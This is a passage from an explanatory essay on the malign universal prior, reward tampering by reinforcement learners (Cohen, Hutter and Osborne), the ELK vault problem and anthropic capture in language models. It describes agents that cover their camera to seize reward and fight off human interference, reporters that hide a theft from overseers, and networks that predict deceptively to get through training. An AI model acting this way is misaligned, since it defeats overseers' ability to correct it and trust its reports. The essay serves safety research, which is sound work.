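Christiano answered that the direct program should be compared with a different rival. If a program can search many worlds for a certain kind of data, it could search for messages that agents have deliberately made easy to find. He thought it extremely likely that such messages are easier to specify than "data used for an important decision", because the agents can choose their form. Cohen's preliminary view was that the two descriptions differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits. Neither wrote out a program, although the answer depends on a difference of that size.

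Christiano was less sure about motives. Cohen's 15 bits and 5 bits together imply that only about one civilisation in a million would try to take over a forecast, which Christiano found surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible". Part of Cohen's reason was that the agents might think somebody is running their program only while its output fits the data, and so fear that a wrong bit would end their world. Cohen guessed that 31 out of 32 civilisations that tried to control their output would do so to survive. Christiano thought such agents would be relying on bad metaphysics. Müller's theory gives one reason to agree, since it implies that switching off a closed simulation leaves its inhabitants' future experiences essentially unchanged.

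### Simulating someone who uses an uncomputable prior

The argument requires the agents to find and simulate people who use the Solomonoff prior. *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), by the blogger nostalgebraist, points out that this can't literally happen. No computer can calculate the prior, so no computable world contains anyone who uses it. Agents who live in a program therefore can't simulate a world that contains such a person.

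The simulators could simulate people who use a computable substitute. But those people would want answers within a reasonable time, so their substitute would probably favour fast programs. A program that generates a universe where life evolves and simulates other universes is extremely slow. According to nostalgebraist, the simulators therefore affect the real prior but can't work out what they want from it, and they may have no influence over the substitute, which they can reason about.

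Simulating the substitute also leads to a loop. Suppose the agents simulate a person whose predictor runs many programs, including the one that generates the agents' own world. Their simulation then contains copies of the agents, who are simulating the same person, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above, because it also has to simulate stars and galaxies that have nothing to do with the prediction. By the time the agents' simulation reaches the moment when the person's predictor reads their channel, that moment is far in their own past, and they can no longer change what they wrote. They could guess the person's future instead, but they might have to guess very far ahead.

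One commenter replied that theorists often study an ideal case and adjust for reality afterwards, and that we can assume competent agents would find a good approximation. The commenter compared each agent to one of ten experts advising a government, who can guess whom the government will trust without building a copy of it and hiring copies of the other nine. nostalgebraist answered that some idealisations fail completely. For example, the thin layer of air next to a wing's surface takes up almost no space, yet a theory of airflow that leaves it out gets the forces wrong. Idealising the agents and the prior may fail in the same way, because each contains the other, and a small error at one level can change what is possible at the next.

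The objection seems strongest against a long series of decisions. Once people act on the prior's forecasts, their history depends on something no program can compute, so agents can't keep imitating it except by luck. The objection is weaker against a single decision, because the history up to the first use of the prior may be computable, and the agents can copy the camera's data up to that moment without knowing any of the prior's values. They need the prior only to judge how much effect a departure from the data would have, and a rough guess might be enough.

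### The cost of computation and the problem of rivals

Running time doesn't affect a program's weight, but it matters to agents with limited computing resources. To change the prediction, they would need to simulate many kinds of universe, search them for important decisions and study their own physics. A critic suggested in 2018 that they might prefer to use those resources for something they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

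Christiano replied that the agents need to do the calculations only once and can then send the results through many channels. Xu adds that the effort required is roughly fixed, while the number of universes in which it could bring a benefit is very large. A civilisation could also commit itself only partly, with little loss. If it holds a lottery with a 1% chance of making the attempt, the programs in which it does so lose less than 7 bits.

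Speed could also be a physical obstacle. An observer program might read a cell of the Game of Life at every tick, and no machine built from such cells could simulate the Earth between ticks. The agents could finish the simulation first and send the results later. But if no machine can change a cell at every tick, they would have to use a slower channel, which may have a longer description.

Christiano conceded that exact history is harder to simulate. If good predictions of our data depend on countless details of the past, the agents need a very precise simulation, which may take more resources than the influence is worth. The prior might then be harmless when applied to real data. An AI that only reasoned about what the prior would predict might still take simulators into account, because it couldn't check whether its own data were historically exact.

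If many civilisations try to influence the same decision, their efforts might cancel out, and realising this might stop them from trying. Xu gives two reasons why they might try anyway. First, a universe's weight falls so quickly with the length of its program that a single universe may dominate. Second, if civilisations in 100 equally simple universes want different things, each could act with a probability of 1%. Each would then have about a hundredth of the total influence on average, which might still be worth having if the prize is a whole universe. This works only if they all keep to the arrangement without being able to communicate. Xu expects them to, because they would all reason in the same way and know that they do.

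Christiano added that if nobody manipulated the prior, the first civilisation to try would gain a great deal of influence, so some would try. The attempts would stop only when manipulators already had so much of the weight that another one would gain little. Cancellation is therefore a poor reason to trust the forecasts, since they would still come mostly from manipulators. But this argument assumes that the agents' programs can gain significant weight, which Cohen disputes.

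Xu also observes that agents have nothing to gain by manipulating the prior if everyone who discovers the problem refuses to use it. This fails if some civilisations never notice the problem, or have so much computing power that they start using a close approximation of the prior as soon as they think of it. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that a predictor's users could adopt a policy of ignoring simulators who hope to influence them. Another replied that a decision maker has to get its picture of the situation from its prior, so if the prior is malign, the manipulation looks to the decision maker like ordinary beliefs about what will happen.

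### Matolcsi's simpler argument

David Matolcsi (2024) thinks the Solomonoff prior isn't essential to the problem and has mostly made it harder to understand. Matolcsi tells a story about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, as accurately as it can. Humans in a dispute with aliens are choosing between going to war and giving in. For each option, they ask the oracle whether their president will approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis.

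By ordinary reasoning, the humans would win the war and the president would be satisfied. But the oracle considers that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes little compute, and there may be millions of simulations for every real case. The simulators would want to influence real oracles, so they would show simulated oracles a president who approves after the humans give in and disapproves after they go to war. If the oracle is probably in such a simulation, the most accurate answer is that giving in will lead to approval.

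To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that in reality the president would approve of war with 90% probability and of giving in with 10% probability. Suppose also that the oracle is 99% confident that it is in a simulation.

| Choice | Approval in reality | Approval in the simulation | Oracle's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 90% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Giving in | 10% | 100% | 99.1% |

The oracle has answered correctly given its beliefs. Matolcsi argues that the humans asked the wrong question, because a probability doesn't measure how much depends on each case. A real decision might affect a large part of a universe, while a simulated one affects only the resources the simulators set aside for it. Suppose the real decision matters a million times as much. War then scores 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 9,000, and giving in scores 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.99, or about 1,001. The humans should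 therefore go to war even if they accept the oracle's 99%.

According to Matolcsi, this is the same argument as Christiano's with a different way of weighing observers. In the oracle story, the simulators outweigh reality by running many simulations. In Christiano's version, they may run only one, but their universe has a short program and the simulation is at a place with a short pointer. If the universe is infinite, there are infinitely many real and simulated oracles, so counting them gives no answer and the Solomonoff prior becomes useful.

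The simpler version avoids Cohen's first objection because the simulators control everything the oracle sees, so they don't have to guess which part of their world a program reads. It also shows that a predictor could be vulnerable without computing anything like the Solomonoff prior. But it doesn't settle how an ideal Solomonoff predictor would behave, since extra copies may add no weight for such a predictor, as with Dai's trillion reconstructions. Matolcsi also concedes that probably none of this matters in practice in the near future, because a truthful oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

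### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument on the grounds that if the Solomonoff prior is the right way to form beliefs, and it gives a high probability to simulators who will interfere, then we should expect interference too. In that case, the predictor's output would be accurate, and nobody would have attacked the predictor.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, published in April 2025, explains what was wrong with this. At a conference on the theory of agents, several researchers, particularly Sam Eisenstat, persuaded Wyeth that the prior leaves out something people know. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so its data must reach a physical predictor. Nothing in the Solomonoff prior implies that it runs on a computer, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to single out a camera that somebody has connected to a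 predictor.

If simulators copy only the data of decision makers, a simulation hypothesis saves most of the bits needed to specify that a stream goes to a predictor. Suppose this takes 60 bits and the hypothesis saves them all. It then gains a factor of 2^60 over the hypothesis that the data come from a camera, but only by explaining why the stream goes to a predictor, which we should have taken for granted. On this view, the extra weight is a mistake in the prior that simulators could exploit. Kosoy makes a similar diagnosis in a review of Xu's post and expects the problem to affect any sufficiently powerful AI whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations.

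Wyeth compares the argument to a case for believing in God. It is surprising that you are a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking creator made the universe and takes a personal interest in beings like you, and perhaps you should find out what the creator wants, to avoid possible punishment. Wyeth had assumed that such reasoning would get negligible weight in Solomonoff induction because of Occam's razor, but now thinks it would get more weight there than we might give it.

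But many things have to go right for the simulators. In Dai's terms, Adversaria has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there without help from the program. If the program had to describe intelligence explicitly, it could use the same description to point at the real predictor in Predictoria. Adversaria's inhabitants also need a lot of computing power and a strong desire to influence other possible worlds. Wyeth suspects that this desire may rest on a philosophical error. The inhabitants may also have to coordinate with rival simulators in other universes, which could be difficult because none of them can calculate the prior they are competing to influence.

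Predictoria must also be computable and preferably simple, since otherwise Adversaria has to run far more simulations to include it. Its inhabitants must be able to reason about Adversaria, because a promise or threat has no effect on people who can't work out what the simulators want. This reasoning becomes harder as their world gets simpler and more limited.

Even if all these conditions hold, Wyeth doesn't expect Adversaria to start far ahead of the alternatives, and it loses weight with every important moment that passes without a departure. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. Any robot that people could build would have to approximate Solomonoff induction, and Wyeth leaves open whether the argument would apply to the approximation.

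## A camera that reads a number off a box

A predictor that only receives data can't run experiments on its footage, but a robot that suspects its camera feed is a recording can hold a hand in front of the lens and check whether the picture changes.

Cohen, who doubted that simulators could find their output channel, studied a case of this kind with Hutter and the Oxford researcher Michael Osborne in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Their agent uses *reinforcement learning*. It chooses actions, receives observations and a number called the reward, and tries to learn which actions lead to high rewards later.

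### Two hypotheses about one number

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is always right, so the designers don't have to work out how to measure goodness. A camera points at the display, software turns the picture into a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers hope that the agent will learn to raise the number by improving the world.

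Nobody can give the agent a perfect model of the real world, so it has to work out for itself what determines the reward. On the *box hypothesis*, the reward is the number on the box. On the *camera hypothesis*, it is the number the camera sees. (Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the camera is closer to the agent's own computation.)

| Situation | On the box | In front of the lens | Reward on the box hypothesis | Reward on the camera hypothesis |
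|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Paper with 0.9 written on it covers the lens | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit every reward the agent receives. Years of ordinary experience therefore don't change their relative odds, just as with two programs that print the same footage. Once a sheet of paper blocks the camera's view of the box, the agent receives 0.9, which immediately rules out the box hypothesis.

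The test has a cost, so an agent needs a reason to run it. Suppose the camera hypothesis takes 10 more bits to describe, which gives it a probability of 1 in 1,025. If it is true, the agent could gain an extra 0.4 per step by keeping a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The test uses up one step, which could have brought a reward of at most 1. Over T steps, it is worth running if

$$\frac{1}{1025}\times 0.4\times T>1$$

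or when T is more than about 2,560. An agent that plans a million steps ahead should therefore run the test. For an agent that cares only about its next five rewards, the expected gain is about 0.002, so it shouldn't bother. If the difference in length were 50 bits, the test would pay only over about three quadrillion steps.

### The six assumptions

The paper's argument rests on six assumptions. The first four imply that an agent will run the test, and the last two concern what happens afterwards. Cohen defends all six in an essay from the same year, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

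Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do. Cohen's example is an agent that talks with a depressed patient. The agent could hardly do better than a human therapist without forming hypotheses about what causes the depression and what might relieve it.

Assumption 2 is that the agent understands what it could gain or lose by learning and acts rationally on that understanding. Cohen thinks ordinary progress will probably produce such agents, but has designed a pessimistic agent that is an exception. It keeps many models that fit its past data and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst outcome. For a plan as unfamiliar as covering the lens, some model will predict a low reward, so the agent avoids it.

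Assumption 3 is that the agent doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis. Whether this holds depends on the agent's task. For a program that has only played chess, "the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is far shorter than a description of the Earth with a computer on it that simulates chess and stores the result. Cohen expects such a program to ignore the longer hypothesis. An agent that does useful work in the real world already has to model computers and cameras, so it needs few extra bits to describe the camera hypothesis.

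The designers might try to teach the agent the difference by holding up the paper themselves and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". But a slightly amended camera hypothesis would still fit the agent's observations: the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen leaves open whether enough complications like this could make the hypothesis so long that the agent would disregard it.

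Assumption 4 is that the agent can run the test and loses little by doing so. This assumption can fail for an agent that plans only a short way ahead, because even a brief experiment takes up much of the time it cares about. It also fails for an agent that stops learning before it could use the result.

Once an agent accepts the camera hypothesis, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and keep anyone from interfering. Assumption 5 is that this is probably possible for an agent with a wide range of actions, unless there is a theoretical argument against it. Cohen thinks physical isolation could provide such an argument. In that design, the agent and a human operator are in a sealed room, the agent can only display text, and it cares only about rewards that arrive before the door opens.

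Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in any contest it can win. Here the agent and people compete for resources. Every further defence of the camera, even against a comet, makes future rewards slightly more certain, so the agent always has a use for energy that people need to grow food. Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Decoder, a technology news site, that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

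Cohen's essay gives a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent whose developers took no care to avoid the problem would violate at least one of the assumptions, which would save us. Cohen meant this figure to be optimistic. It is a personal judgement about machines that didn't exist, and the case for Assumptions 5 and 6 is much less precise than the case for the test with the paper.

### Whether the agent pursues its reward

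Critics mostly dispute that the agent would want the number at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the researcher Alex Turner argued that reward changes an agent during training without becoming its goal. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens the routines that recognise trash and put it away, so the robot may end up caring about tidy rooms and not about reward. Critics can therefore accept that an advanced agent would think of the camera hypothesis but deny that it would act on it, just as a person can predict that a drug would feel better than anything else and still refuse to take it.

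Cohen treats this as an objection to Assumption 1 and replies with an example. An agent plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first attempts at each game to find out what raises the score, and then do those things. Cohen considers this the same as deliberately pursuing reward, and argues that an agent that has learned to do it in games would discover that it works elsewhere too.

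Another objection compares training with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but didn't make most of them care about it. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can test a behaviour only in real lives. It has had little time to respond to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test how an agent would behave in situations that have never occurred, and correct that behaviour.

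The video games show that a capable agent must learn from its score, but not that it would choose a card with a 1 on it over a better world if it understood both. In ordinary training, as long as nothing covers the lens, an agent that pursues the number on the box earns exactly the same rewards as one that pursues the number in the camera, so the designers can't tell from the rewards which agent they have. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already know about reward when this kind of training begins. He still doesn't expect it to arise without special encouragement.

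### Questions that no action can settle

When a predictor can act, each hypothesis ν has to give a probability to the data o for every sequence of actions a that the agent might take. Two hypotheses are beyond the reach of any test only if

$$\nu_1(o\mid a)=\nu_2(o\mid a)\quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } o$$

This is a much stronger condition than agreeing on the data so far. The box and camera hypotheses don't meet it, because they make different predictions about what happens if the agent raises the paper.

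The agent could also ask whether the reward is what the camera sees or what travels down the wire from the camera to the computer. It could test this by feeding a different number into the wire. The next candidate might be the memory cell that stores the reward, but some of these tests are unwise even if they are possible. In Cohen's view, an agent that is already almost certain of the maximum reward has little reason to break open its own computer and risk damaging its ability to act, so it would leave that question open.

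A complete simulation of the room does meet the condition. Suppose a computer simulates the box, the paper, the camera and the agent's arm. When the agent raises the paper, the computer calculates what the camera would read and sends 0.9, the same number the real room would have produced. If this holds for every action, no experiment can change the odds between the room and the simulation, just as no footage could change the odds between a webcam and a perfect copy of its feed.

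Acting does rule out cruder imitations, such as a recording, which fails when the agent puts a hand in front of the lens and the picture doesn't change. Storing a separate recording for every possible response soon becomes infeasible, since two possible actions at each of 100 steps give 2^100 sequences. An imitation that passes such tests has to work out what the room would do, so the remaining hypotheses all contain something that behaves like a room, though they can still differ on whether it is a physical room or a calculation.

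### The vault and the picture over the lens

The opposite case is a predictor that forecasts a camera's footage but can't test anything. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault with a diamond on a pedestal and many devices to protect it. The predictor receives the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions for the devices, and forecasts what the camera will show. A separate search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

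Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and put a picture of it over the lens. The predicted footage is the same, so people who judge by the footage can't tell the difference. The predictor's internal estimate of the vault may nevertheless be quite different, as in these invented figures:

| Proposed actions | Probability that the camera shows a diamond | Probability that the diamond is in the vault |
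|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors | 99% | 98% |
| Let a thief cover the lens with a picture | 99% | 2% |

Christiano and colleagues explain how this could happen by assuming that the predictor uses a *Bayes net*, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. One variable might be the diamond's location and another the voltage on a wire. The predictor fills in the past footage and the proposed actions, calculates probabilities for everything else, and reads off the future footage. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a picture will cover the lens, those probabilities must include the picture somewhere.

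The estimates in the table differ because the proposed actions differ. If the past footage and the actions were identical in both cases, the predictor would do the same calculation and reach the same estimate. It could only divide its probability between a safe diamond and a picture.

Training also rewards the predictor for keeping track of the picture only if the picture sometimes affects the footage. In one of the report's examples, a thief puts up a fake screen that later rips. Suppose the footage shows a rip on 1% of the days when a fake screen is up. A predictor that keeps track of the screen forecasts a rip with 1% probability, while one that ignores it might forecast 0.01%. The second loses about 0.05 bits more per day on average, or 52 bits over a thousand such days. If fake screens never ripped or otherwise affected the footage, the predictor's loss would be no higher if it left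 the diamond out of its calculations, and there might then be no estimate to read. One of the report's informal criteria for saying that a model knows a fact is that the fact affects the model's loss.

Even when the estimate exists, somebody has to find it among the predictor's variables and put it into words. The report proposes training a second program, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the correct answers in cases simple enough for them to be sure. Two kinds of reporter could pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person would conclude. If a thief takes the diamond and covers the lens so that nobody notices the theft, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

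Both reporters give the right answers on all the training questions, so again the data can't separate them. If the people who supply the answers ever make a mistake, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake. A preference for short programs favors the translator only sometimes. The translator needs only a few concepts, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, translating "diamond" into its variables may take more bits than simulating a person.

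*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which also published the report, discusses a proposal to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The simulator in the example answers yes in both situations, so the proposal would seem to penalise it. But a bad reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that fits the footage, then describe that situation. Its answers could vary as much as the proposal required without revealing what the predictor had inferred about the diamond.

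The predictor can't act, but people outside the vault can. The report considers having a trusted person operate the devices, secretly tamper with the camera and then record what really happened. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a tireless viewer who checks for every trick a human operator could have thought of. The second reporter would pass every such test and still miss a theft that relied on physics no person understood.

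## A language model whose data come from the internet

The predictor in the vault forecasts the footage of a single camera. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies the same picture to language models, most of whose data did not come from cameras. *Pre-training*, the first stage of a language model's training, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web.

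Hubinger and colleagues use the term "camera" for the entire process that turns events in the world into a model's training data. People write about what happens, websites publish some of it, a scraper downloads pages, filters throw some of them away, and software cuts the rest into tokens. Every stage affects which token comes next, so a model that predicts well has to learn something about all of them.

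A simpler theory is that the model only imitates one author at a time. Hubinger and colleagues find this implausible for capable models, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect a model to represent an author's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant events only roughly.

People use the model by giving it a *prompt*, a text to continue. A prompt works like an observation. You can ask what follows a web page reporting that the diamond is in the vault, but not what follows if the diamond is really there. The model's answer also depends on the information it already has. For example, if a prompt reports that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about Hubinger might infer that the reason was a wish to be near family, while a model with the information that Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area might infer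 that it was an earthquake.

### Date, author and prompt

A webcam's frames arrive in order, but the pages in a language model's data come from many different years, and the model has to estimate when each one was written and collected. This matters when somebody asks for a text from the future. Suppose a prompt begins with the heading of a research post dated 2050. Either the scraper was still running in 2050, or somebody made up the date earlier. If the made-up date is nine times as probable, the forecast gives 90% of its probability to today's writing about an imagined 2050, even if the model could have made a serious attempt at predicting a real post from that year.

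Hubinger and colleagues tried this on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. It often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as fake, although it had classified the same articles as real with earlier dates. But it could classify an article as fake when dated 2050 and as real when dated 2100, and it classified a report of snow in New York dated July as real. The researchers took these results as only weak evidence that such models treat texts about the future as fiction.

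The author is hidden too. In 1990, the record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players. By 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. To see how sharp this inference can be, suppose that computers played 1% of the games in a collection, and that half of their games reach a certain standard but only one human game in 100,000 does. The odds that a game of this standard came from a computer are

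$$\frac{0.01\times 0.5}{0.99\times 0.00001}\approx 505$$

to 1, so the model should continue with the moves a computer would choose.

The same inference could apply to research. If a prompt describes a brilliant solution to a problem that people are unlikely to solve soon, the most likely author may be an AI. Some AIs might publish such a text to manipulate its readers, and a model that predicts the text accurately would produce manipulative text too. The training data need not include text from such an AI, because the model only needs to represent the possibility that one exists. In one test, text-davinci-002 wrote an article about the future of AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had further trained that model to act as an assistant, which may have made it more likely to describe an author as an AI.

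A text may also be a prompt rather than a genuine document. Prompts appear on the web, and an improbable text is sometimes easier to explain as a prompt than as a report of something that happened. If the model treats a request for a research paper as a prompt, the best continuation might be more instructions rather than the paper. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, notes that a model fresh from pre-training may follow a quiz question with another, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions usually come in lists.

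Disguising prompts perfectly would be difficult, because some things are easier to check than to produce. A genuine page from the future might contain the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge by cryptographers. Someone who doesn't know the factors can't put them in a fake page, but anyone can check them by multiplying. Hubinger and colleagues therefore hope for a model that can recognise that a text is a prompt and still predict what would follow if it were real.

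A related problem arises because a language model generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input. If the model infers that it generated the text so far, almost any prediction it makes about the next token will be correct, because its prediction determines that token.

### Fixed cameras and general inductors

All these hidden facts concern ordinary events on Earth. Hubinger and colleagues describe two kinds of predictor, which differ in whether they also consider sources elsewhere. A *fixed-camera predictor* considers only physical data-collection processes of a given kind, such as scrapers that download certain websites between 2015 and 2022, though it can be unsure about details like the exact date the scraping ended. A *general inductor* considers every computable process as a possible source. Their example is Solomonoff induction.

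Both can average the forecasts of their possible sources by weight, as Solomonoff induction does with programs, but they include different sources.

| Possible source of the text | Fixed-camera predictor | General inductor |
|---|---|---|
| A scraper that ran until 2022 | Included | Included |
| A scraper that ran until 2023 | Included | Included |
| A scraper in a simulated copy of the Earth | Excluded | Included |
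| Any other computation that prints the same text | Excluded | Included |

If simulations that are about to diverge from the real internet have 20% of a general inductor's weight, the simulators choose 20% of its forecast. The simulators have no influence on a fixed-camera predictor.

The fixed-camera predictor gets this protection from its starting assumptions, not from learning whether it is in a simulation. If it were in one, it would make the same forecasts and be wrong when the simulators intervened. That is acceptable if one only wants forecasts about the ordinary world. However, the word "physical" may not exclude enough. The full-scale reconstructions that Wei Dai imagined in Adversaria would contain real computers running real scrapers. To exclude those, the predictor would need a way to specify which planet's scrapers count.

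### Anthropic capture

Hubinger and colleagues call it *anthropic capture* when a predictor gives so much weight to simulations that the simulators can control its forecasts. An affected language model might interrupt an ordinary story to report that the agents running the simulation had suddenly altered the world.

A predictor can be captured if it starts with a high prior probability that its data come from a simulation. In Christiano's argument, the simulators live in a universe with simpler laws, but a future AI on Earth could also run many simulations of the predictor to influence what the original predicts. If the predictor already gives these simulations most of the weight, capture can happen with any prompt.

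The other route begins with an improbable prompt. Hubinger and colleagues encounter it in one of their own safety proposals. To stop a forecast from influencing the events it describes, people could promise to ignore the forecast if a random number generator produces a certain number. They would then write a prompt in which the generator produces that number. But a simulator might also arrange for that number to appear.

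Suppose a predictor starts with odds of one to 2^30, or about one to a billion, that its source is a simulation. Suppose also that simulators would arrange the convenient number one time in 32. The odds after reading the prompt depend on how improbable the number is in the real world:

| Length of the random number | Its probability in the real world | Odds of simulation to reality |
|---|---|---|
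| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 1 to 34 million |
| 30 bits | 1 in a billion | 1 to 32 |
| 40 bits | 1 in a trillion | 32 to 1 |

Just 40 bits in a prompt can completely change the forecast of a predictor that initially assigns a probability near 1 to its data being real. A prompt for a scientific breakthrough could be just as improbable, though nobody can calculate its probability as precisely.

An ideal Solomonoff predictor can lose only a limited total amount by predicting departures that don't happen, because each wrong forecast reduces the weight of the programs responsible. A deployed language model usually lacks this protection because its parameters stay fixed after training and each new conversation starts from the same state. A prompt that triggers capture today can therefore trigger it again tomorrow.

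### Why a prompt can't rule out simulation

Hubinger and colleagues argue that prompts can't solve this problem, because anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation. Like a frame of footage, a prompt multiplies the odds that the text comes from a simulation by a factor, which is the prompt's probability in a simulation divided by its probability in reality. For any text, a general inductor's hypotheses include programs that simulate a world containing it, so this factor is never zero.

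Prompts can still change the odds in either direction. The probability of simulation before reading a text must equal the average probability afterward, weighted by the predicted probability of each text. So if some texts raise it, others must lower it. Simulators who care about major decisions might have little interest in pancake recipes. If a recipe is a thousand times rarer in simulations than in reality, reading one reduces the odds of simulation by a factor of a thousand. Unfortunately, this makes forecasts safest for texts like recipes, where errors matter least.

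A prompt can reduce the problem of AI authors more easily than the problem of simulators. If the prompt gives the model strong evidence that a text dates from 1990, a powerful AI is unlikely to have written it. The date doesn't protect against simulators, who can also simulate 1990.

### Whether the general inductor is simpler to learn

Developers train a network on text and get whatever predictor the training produces. Hubinger and colleagues think the general inductor may be the simplest predictor for training to find. Any good predictor needs a model of the world, so they compare only what has to be added to that model. A general inductor needs an instruction to search for the data streams that fit what it has read. A fixed-camera predictor also needs a rule about which sources count, and this rule has to work in unfamiliar cases, for example if nobody is left to collect or sort the data.

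The training text may not correct the model's choice of predictor. If a simulated internet matches the real one throughout training, a general inductor and a predictor with an added rule about sources can fit the data equally well. Suppose the rule takes 50 extra bits. If training favoured short descriptions as strongly as the Solomonoff prior does, the general inductor would have an advantage of 2^50 to 1, and more text of the same kind wouldn't reduce it.

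One objection is that the world model already contains most of the rule. A model that has read about web scraping has some representation of scrapers and websites, so pointing to them could take few bits. Hubinger and colleagues partly agree, since they call the camera just another fact about the world. The difficult part is extending the rule to new cases. But a short pointer would greatly reduce the advantage, and nobody has measured the pointer's length in a real network.

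A second objection is that thinking about simulations doesn't help a network predict web pages, so training might never devote any of the network's capacity to it. Hubinger and colleagues consider this possible, but reply that a network which learns a very general way of searching for explanations would get the simulation hypothesis as a side effect. The argument therefore depends on whether real networks learn such a search. Researchers also disagree about whether transformers, the usual kind of network for language models, approximate Solomonoff induction. Young and Witbrock argued in 2024 that they do, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view.

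Training also penalizes a general inductor for predicting interventions that don't happen. By the end of training, it should rarely predict one in the middle of an ordinary web page. If it still predicts interventions, it would do so in situations unlike the training text, such as the improbable prompts people might use to get exceptional work from the model.

Hubinger and colleagues regard a third possibility as more dangerous. The network could become an agent with its own goal that predicts text well only to get through training. Such an agent wouldn't need a built-in rule about scrapers, because it could work out during training which predictions serve its goal. But it would need a description of the goal, and "predict the next token" is about as simple as any long-term goal. The researchers therefore think pre-training is less likely to produce a deceptive agent than training a model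 to satisfy human preferences, which are very complicated to describe.

They add that pre-training gives a network little reason to learn about its own situation, which a deceptive agent would have to understand. Jacob Pfau questioned this in a comment on the forum version of the report (evhub, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023; evhub is Hubinger's username). Pfau expected a model to gain more from understanding its situation as developers clean their data more. For instance, a model that knows they delete duplicate pages can predict that a page it has already read is unlikely to come up again. Hubinger replied that such knowledge does help in pre-training, but less than in training where a model acts in the world.

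### What the remedies can do

The easiest remedy is to use more probable prompts. Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking for no more than the model can actually produce, since asking for more makes strange explanations more likely without improving the work. In the random-number example, shortening the number from 40 bits to 10 reduces the odds of simulation by a factor of about a billion. But the most valuable requests are often for things that are unlikely to exist, and this remedy doesn't help if the prior probability of simulation is already high.

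Simpler data collection would shorten the fixed-camera predictor's extra rule. If developers used a plain list of websites and few filters, the rule might take 10 extra bits instead of 50. The general inductor's advantage would then fall from about a quadrillion to one down to about a thousand to one, a large improvement that still might not change which predictor training produces. Less filtering would also make learning about its own training less useful to the model, which should ease Pfau's worry.

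Developers could help with the ordinary hidden facts by labeling each training text with its true date and web address. A prompt with the address of a research forum and a date in 2050 would then be less likely to produce a parody or a present-day article. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers publicly commit to never using false labels in training. False labels in prompts would still be safe, provided the model has learned to predict its training data and not every stream that looks similar. The labels give a general inductor little protection, because simulators can copy them.

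Another idea is a predictor that considers simulations but refuses on principle to let them influence its output, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that training could produce such a predictor without also making it more like an agent, which they want to avoid.

The remaining option is to inspect the network's internals, which could in principle show whether a model represents its source as a set of scrapers or searches over data streams of every kind. Hubinger and colleagues think that only such inspection could give real confidence. Inspection faces the same difficulty as the reporter in the vault example, since somebody has to find the right internal variables and interpret them correctly. Experiments on what real models infer about their data have begun to test parts of this.

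### Whether today's models are still predictors

All of this assumes that a language model predicts text, but developers now do much more than pre-train. According to *What Broke & Why*, after pre-training they usually train the model on example answers, then on people's choices between pairs of its answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as calculations or code.

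This later training has no obvious camera, because the data are no longer collected from the world. The model writes the text itself, and the developers reinforce the parts that score well. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless considered it plausible that the resulting model is still a predictor and behaves as if it had a permanent prompt. They called this the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

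The mathematical case for it comes from a result by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues. Many training methods subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's probabilities move away from those of the pre-trained model. (The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence.) If training reaches the best possible trade-off, the new probability of an answer y is

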